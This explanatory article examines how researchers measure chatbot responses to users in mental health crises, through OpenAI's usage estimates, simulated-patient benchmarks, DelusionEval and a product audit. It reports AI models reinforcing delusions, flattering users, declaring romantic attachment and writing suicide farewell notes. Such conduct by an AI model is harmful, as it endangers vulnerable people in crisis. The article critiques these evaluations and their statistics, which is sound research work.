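OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an assistant answered 5% of those messages badly, such failures would occur once in 200,000 messages, which is about the lowest rate OpenAI's simulations can measure. Researchers who study this risk therefore have to find or create the relevant conversations. They have used company logs, simulated users and the chats of people who came to harm. Their headline results range from harmful behaviour in 86% of replies to no failures.

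### How 0.15% becomes more than a million people

The estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives shares of ChatGPT's weekly users and of all messages. The last column of the table multiplies the user shares by 800 million, because Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

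| What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Signs of suicidal thinking, planning or intent (definitions differ, see below) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

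By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share hadn't changed, the figure for suicide would have reached 1.5 million. But OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed.

The two suicide figures measure different things. The user share counts people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message share also counts implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Someone who tells ChatGPT every night that they wish they were dead, but never mentions a plan, might add to the message share and not to the user share. One person can also fall into several rows, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

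We can't tell from a weekly share how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would also be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 7.8% if they were different people each week. The true figure must be somewhere in between, and a company that can follow accounts over time could work it out.

False alarms can outnumber rare cases, as explained earlier, and OpenAI says it has to accept some to catch a useful fraction of real cases. Suppose everyone sends 25 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. If a single flag is enough to count someone, the detector will mistakenly count about 0.025% of users, or 200,000 people out of 800 million. That would be more than a third of the 560,000 in the first row. Missed cases lower the estimate, and it excludes people who hide their state from ChatGPT.

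Other sources give very different shares, partly because they define the subject differently. epocrates, a medical information service, summarises a study of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% met a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem. Among the European and American donors described earlier, mental health was the main topic of 5.7% of conversations, about 27 times the share. The donors were long-term users who handed over whole histories, and a general topic label includes many conversations that the conservative definition excludes. It is not known how much of the gap comes from each difference.

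Agreement between sources can also mislead. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 0.05% of turns in WildChat for self-harm, the same percentage that OpenAI reports for suicidal messages on ChatGPT. This match isn't a good reason to trust WildChat on this subject, because it looks like a coincidence. The classifier may flag self-harm content in a short story, and it missed most toxic prompts when researchers tested it on chatbot traffic.

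### Better replies, in tests and in traffic

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies. It measured the improvement both on difficult test conversations and in production traffic, which allows a rare comparison between the two. In the table, a failure is any reply that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's description of desired behaviour.

| Subject | Test failures, previous GPT-5 | Test failures, updated GPT-5 | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in production traffic |
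|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For two of the three subjects, the tests showed a larger improvement than the traffic did, perhaps partly because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that existing models did not yet handle well. The old model was bound to do badly on them, so it might have scored better on a second attempt even without any changes. The comparison isn't exact, since the traffic figure for suicide also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

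OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent average production traffic, so multiplying the 8% by 560,000 people would not show that ChatGPT fails about 45,000 of them a week.

The traffic figures don't give the number either, because OpenAI published how far the failure rate fell but not the starting rate. A fall of 65% could mean from 30% to 10.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people received one reply that mattered, about 59,000 would get a bad one in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. Even the true rate would leave some doubt about what counts as bad, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

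### Transluce's simulated patients

Outsiders can't measure that starting rate, but they can test many models on the same simulated crises. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest such test in August 2026. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania and had them talk to 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, producing more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Clinicians already understand how half of these behaviours affect people in crisis, but the rest, such as helping with fiction about suicide, are less clear-cut.

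The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models also almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Their remaining failures tended to come when the user asked for help with a practical task, such as writing farewell notes to relatives or a story whose details suggested that it was about the user's own death. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note, and a scorer who checks only for a hotline number would pass that reply.

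To help Transluce make its simulated users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent it anonymised patterns of how people talk about mental health, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce revised its simulated users to match these patterns more closely and used them to check how realistic the users were. It also released a dataset describing the patterns, so other researchers can check their own simulated users against it.

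This addresses the lack of realism described earlier, but it doesn't show how much the old simulated users distorted the results. To find out, researchers would need to run the same models with both the old and revised users and compare the failure rates. The patterns also come only from ChatGPT and Claude, so they may be a poor guide to how people in crisis talk to a companion app.

Transluce designed many of the 157 simulated users as difficult edge cases, so the 2–36% range is not an estimate of what happens to real users. The models can still be compared with each other, because each was tested with the same simulated users.

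### The API and the app

Most evaluators test models through the API, while most people in crisis use an app. The two can differ in hidden instructions, memory of earlier chats and safeguards around the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare them. Transluce found that, apart from banners pointing to crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs.

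That seems to conflict with the finding by Kirgis and colleagues, described earlier, that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on ChatGPT's website. Both may be right, since the difference between the API and the app can vary by model. Transluce couldn't test the older models in their apps because the companies now offer them only through the API. Its comparison of old and new models therefore covers only API versions and doesn't show how GPT-4o treated people on ChatGPT in 2024.

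Referral counts can miss the banners, because a tester who uses the API sees only the model's text. A user who would have seen a crisis line on the screen then looks like someone who received nothing. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, October 2026) reports on research finding that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. How to interpret a result like this depends partly on whether the testers counted what the app displays around the reply.

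### Whether clinicians believe the simulated users

Developers want assistants to be warm and to validate people's feelings, but these habits can worsen some illnesses. Someone with obsessive fears, for instance, may repeatedly ask for reassurance, and each kind answer may strengthen the compulsion. SIM-VAIL, a framework described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), tests for this less obvious danger. A language model plays users with different psychological vulnerabilities, who put pressure on the chatbot under test. SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots in ten-turn conversations, using automated scores calibrated against clinicians' judgements.

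VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, focuses on suicide risk. One language model plays a user with a given level of risk and style of disclosing it, and another judges the chatbot's replies. In a validation study of an early version, scores were stable whichever model acted as judge. But clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well the conversations reflected the intended risk and style of disclosure.

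The second problem is more serious for a safety test. Suppose the script calls for a user at high risk, but the model playing him mentions only that he sleeps badly. A chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime will be marked as missing a suicidal user, although a clinician reading the same words might have done no better. If the model instead describes a suicide plan in its first message, almost any chatbot will pass. A consistent judge can't correct for either error. Spring Health has continued to develop the test, and in September 2026 it opened a new set of criteria, about harm from other people, for public comment (Spring Health, 2026).

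*K-Bench* (2026) describes itself as the first mental health benchmark to compare its synthetic patients directly with real conversations between people and AI. It covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse in conversations of up to 20 turns, and concludes that current models can perform remarkably well when risk emerges gradually. This is a more positive finding than Nix reports, but the two don't necessarily contradict each other, because test results depend on the cases testers write and what they accept as a good reply.

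OpenAI's public test, MentalHealthBench, followed on 23 September 2026. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed experts and intended it to cover everyday stress, difficult relationships and caring for someone else, as well as emergencies. A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), says that the benchmark's 1,215 conversations are synthetic and that OpenAI generated them with privacy-preserving techniques. The mention of privacy suggests that real conversations played some part, since wholly invented ones would not need such techniques.

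According to the same brief, the conversations are in 19 languages, and the users include teenagers and carers as well as adults. That fills gaps left by the donated histories, which contain no children, and by English-only tests. But the test's makers chose how many conversations of each type to include, so a model's average score doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails.

### Chats chosen because something went wrong

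Real conversations avoid the problem of unconvincing actors. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The chats come from the collection behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, the study mentioned at the start, and some participants came through the Human Line Project.

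Moore and colleagues used resampling on stretches of up to 20 messages. A new model answered each user message in turn, given the original conversation up to that point rather than its own earlier replies. GPT-5.1 then checked each reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm.

Moore and colleagues also scored the original replies, and had GPT-4o answer the same messages again.

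| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, answering again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic (flattering or too agreeable) | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Although at least 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o, the first two columns differ, mainly because of how the researchers chose the conversations. Eight team members read candidate stretches and kept those that showed the behaviour they were looking for. If a model endorses a delusion in half of its replies to a certain kind of message, and researchers keep only the conversations where it did so, they will find the fault in every original reply. When the same model answers again, about half of its new replies will be harmless. The same effect is weaker in DelusionEval because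 it scores every reply in a stretch, including those that played no part in its selection.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The original model is unknown for 26% of the replies, and people using ChatGPT may have had a different version of GPT-4o, with hidden instructions and memories of earlier chats that the test leaves out. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that their figures may understate the problem in some real products. Researchers could separate these causes from selection by randomly choosing stretches of the same transcripts, without looking at the assistant's replies, and having GPT-4o answer those. Any gap that remained couldn't be due to selection.

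The apparent improvement depends on the baseline. Measured against the original replies, GPT-5.4 reduced delusional behaviour by 70.6 percentage points. But GPT-4o also showed a 35.9-point reduction when it simply answered again, so only about half of GPT-5.4's reduction can be credited to the newer model, and the second column is the fair comparison.

People whose conversations went well are missing, so the percentages don't measure how common delusional replies are or establish what caused the harm. Even if 86% of the replies to harmed users were delusional, we would still need to know how often unharmed users with similar beliefs got such replies. The 18 people each contributed between 3 and 99 stretches, so some count for much more than others. Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons leaving out one person at a time, and the direction of the results held, but 18 people can't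 represent everyone who has had such an experience.

The judge adds some noise, as it matched human labels only 77.9% of the time. The old conversation can also make a new model look worse than it is. If the assistant in the transcript has already agreed that the user is a prophet, the new model may give replies it would never have reached by itself.

The transcripts are useful for their length. In one comparison, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added the 350 messages that came before, this rose to 41.1%. Transluce's conversations average about 20 messages and SIM-VAIL's have ten turns, so both end long before this effect could appear. OpenAI reports over 95% reliability for its latest models as of October 2025 on its own set of difficult long conversations, but outsiders can't compare that set with the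 transcripts.

### Six cases from one product's logs

DelusionEval starts from cases of harm, whereas Stamatis and colleagues (2026) looked for risk in the ordinary traffic of one mental health product. They audited 20,000 conversations with the help of an automated judge, and drew 600 at random to check for cases it might have missed. Reviewers confirmed six cases of risk among the 600. The judge had flagged all six, and all six users had received crisis resources.

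A perfect result from six cases proves little. If the judge catches a share *s* of risky conversations, the chance that it catches six out of six is *s*⁶. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the lowest plausible value of *s* is the one that makes this chance 2.5%:

*s⁶ = 0.025, so s = 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.54*

The judge's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, could therefore be from 54% to 100%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few cases.) The same interval applies to the share of at-risk users who received crisis resources. A product that failed one such user in ten would still get six in a row right 53% of the time.

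Six cases in 600 is 1%, which would mean about 200 among the audit's 20,000 conversations, although anything from roughly 75 to 430 is plausible. If there were 200 and the judge caught only 54%, it would have missed 92. To show that the judge catches at least 95%, the researchers would need about 72 confirmed cases without a miss. At one case per hundred conversations, they would have to read about 7,200 chosen at random. They could look for misses more quickly by reading more of the conversations that the judge rated as borderline.

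The product's maker co-authored the study and had an interest in a good result. It also had the logs, and the study might not have happened without its involvement. An independent team could reduce the concern about bias by rereading the 600 conversations without knowing the judge's decisions. Even then, the result would cover only one product, whose users came looking for mental health support. Those users differ from someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a will and mentions near the end that it needs to be finished by Friday. Receiving crisis resources is also a low standard, since Transluce found that a reply can include them and still help the user prepare for death.

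| Source | Who is in it | What it can estimate | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly shares | ChatGPT's active users | Roughly how many people show recognisable signs of a crisis | How many get a bad reply; people who hide their distress; other companies' users |
| Transluce | 157 simulated users, many of them edge cases | How 77 model variants differ when they face the same users | How often real users get a harmful reply |
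| SIM-VAIL | Simulated users with different vulnerabilities | Which chatbots respond badly to which vulnerabilities under pressure | How often this happens without such pressure |
| VERA-MH | Simulated users at different levels of suicide risk | How chatbots compare on one consistent scale | Whether the scores hold for real people, given doubts about realism |
| MentalHealthBench | Synthetic adults, teenagers and carers | How well models meet experts' criteria, including outside emergencies | The failure rate on ChatGPT |
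| DelusionEval | 18 people who reported harm | How models continue the same dangerous conversations, and the effect of length | How common such conversations are; whether the replies caused the harm |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Users of one mental health product | The rough share of its conversations that involve risk | Whether its failure rate is 1% or 40%; anything about other products |
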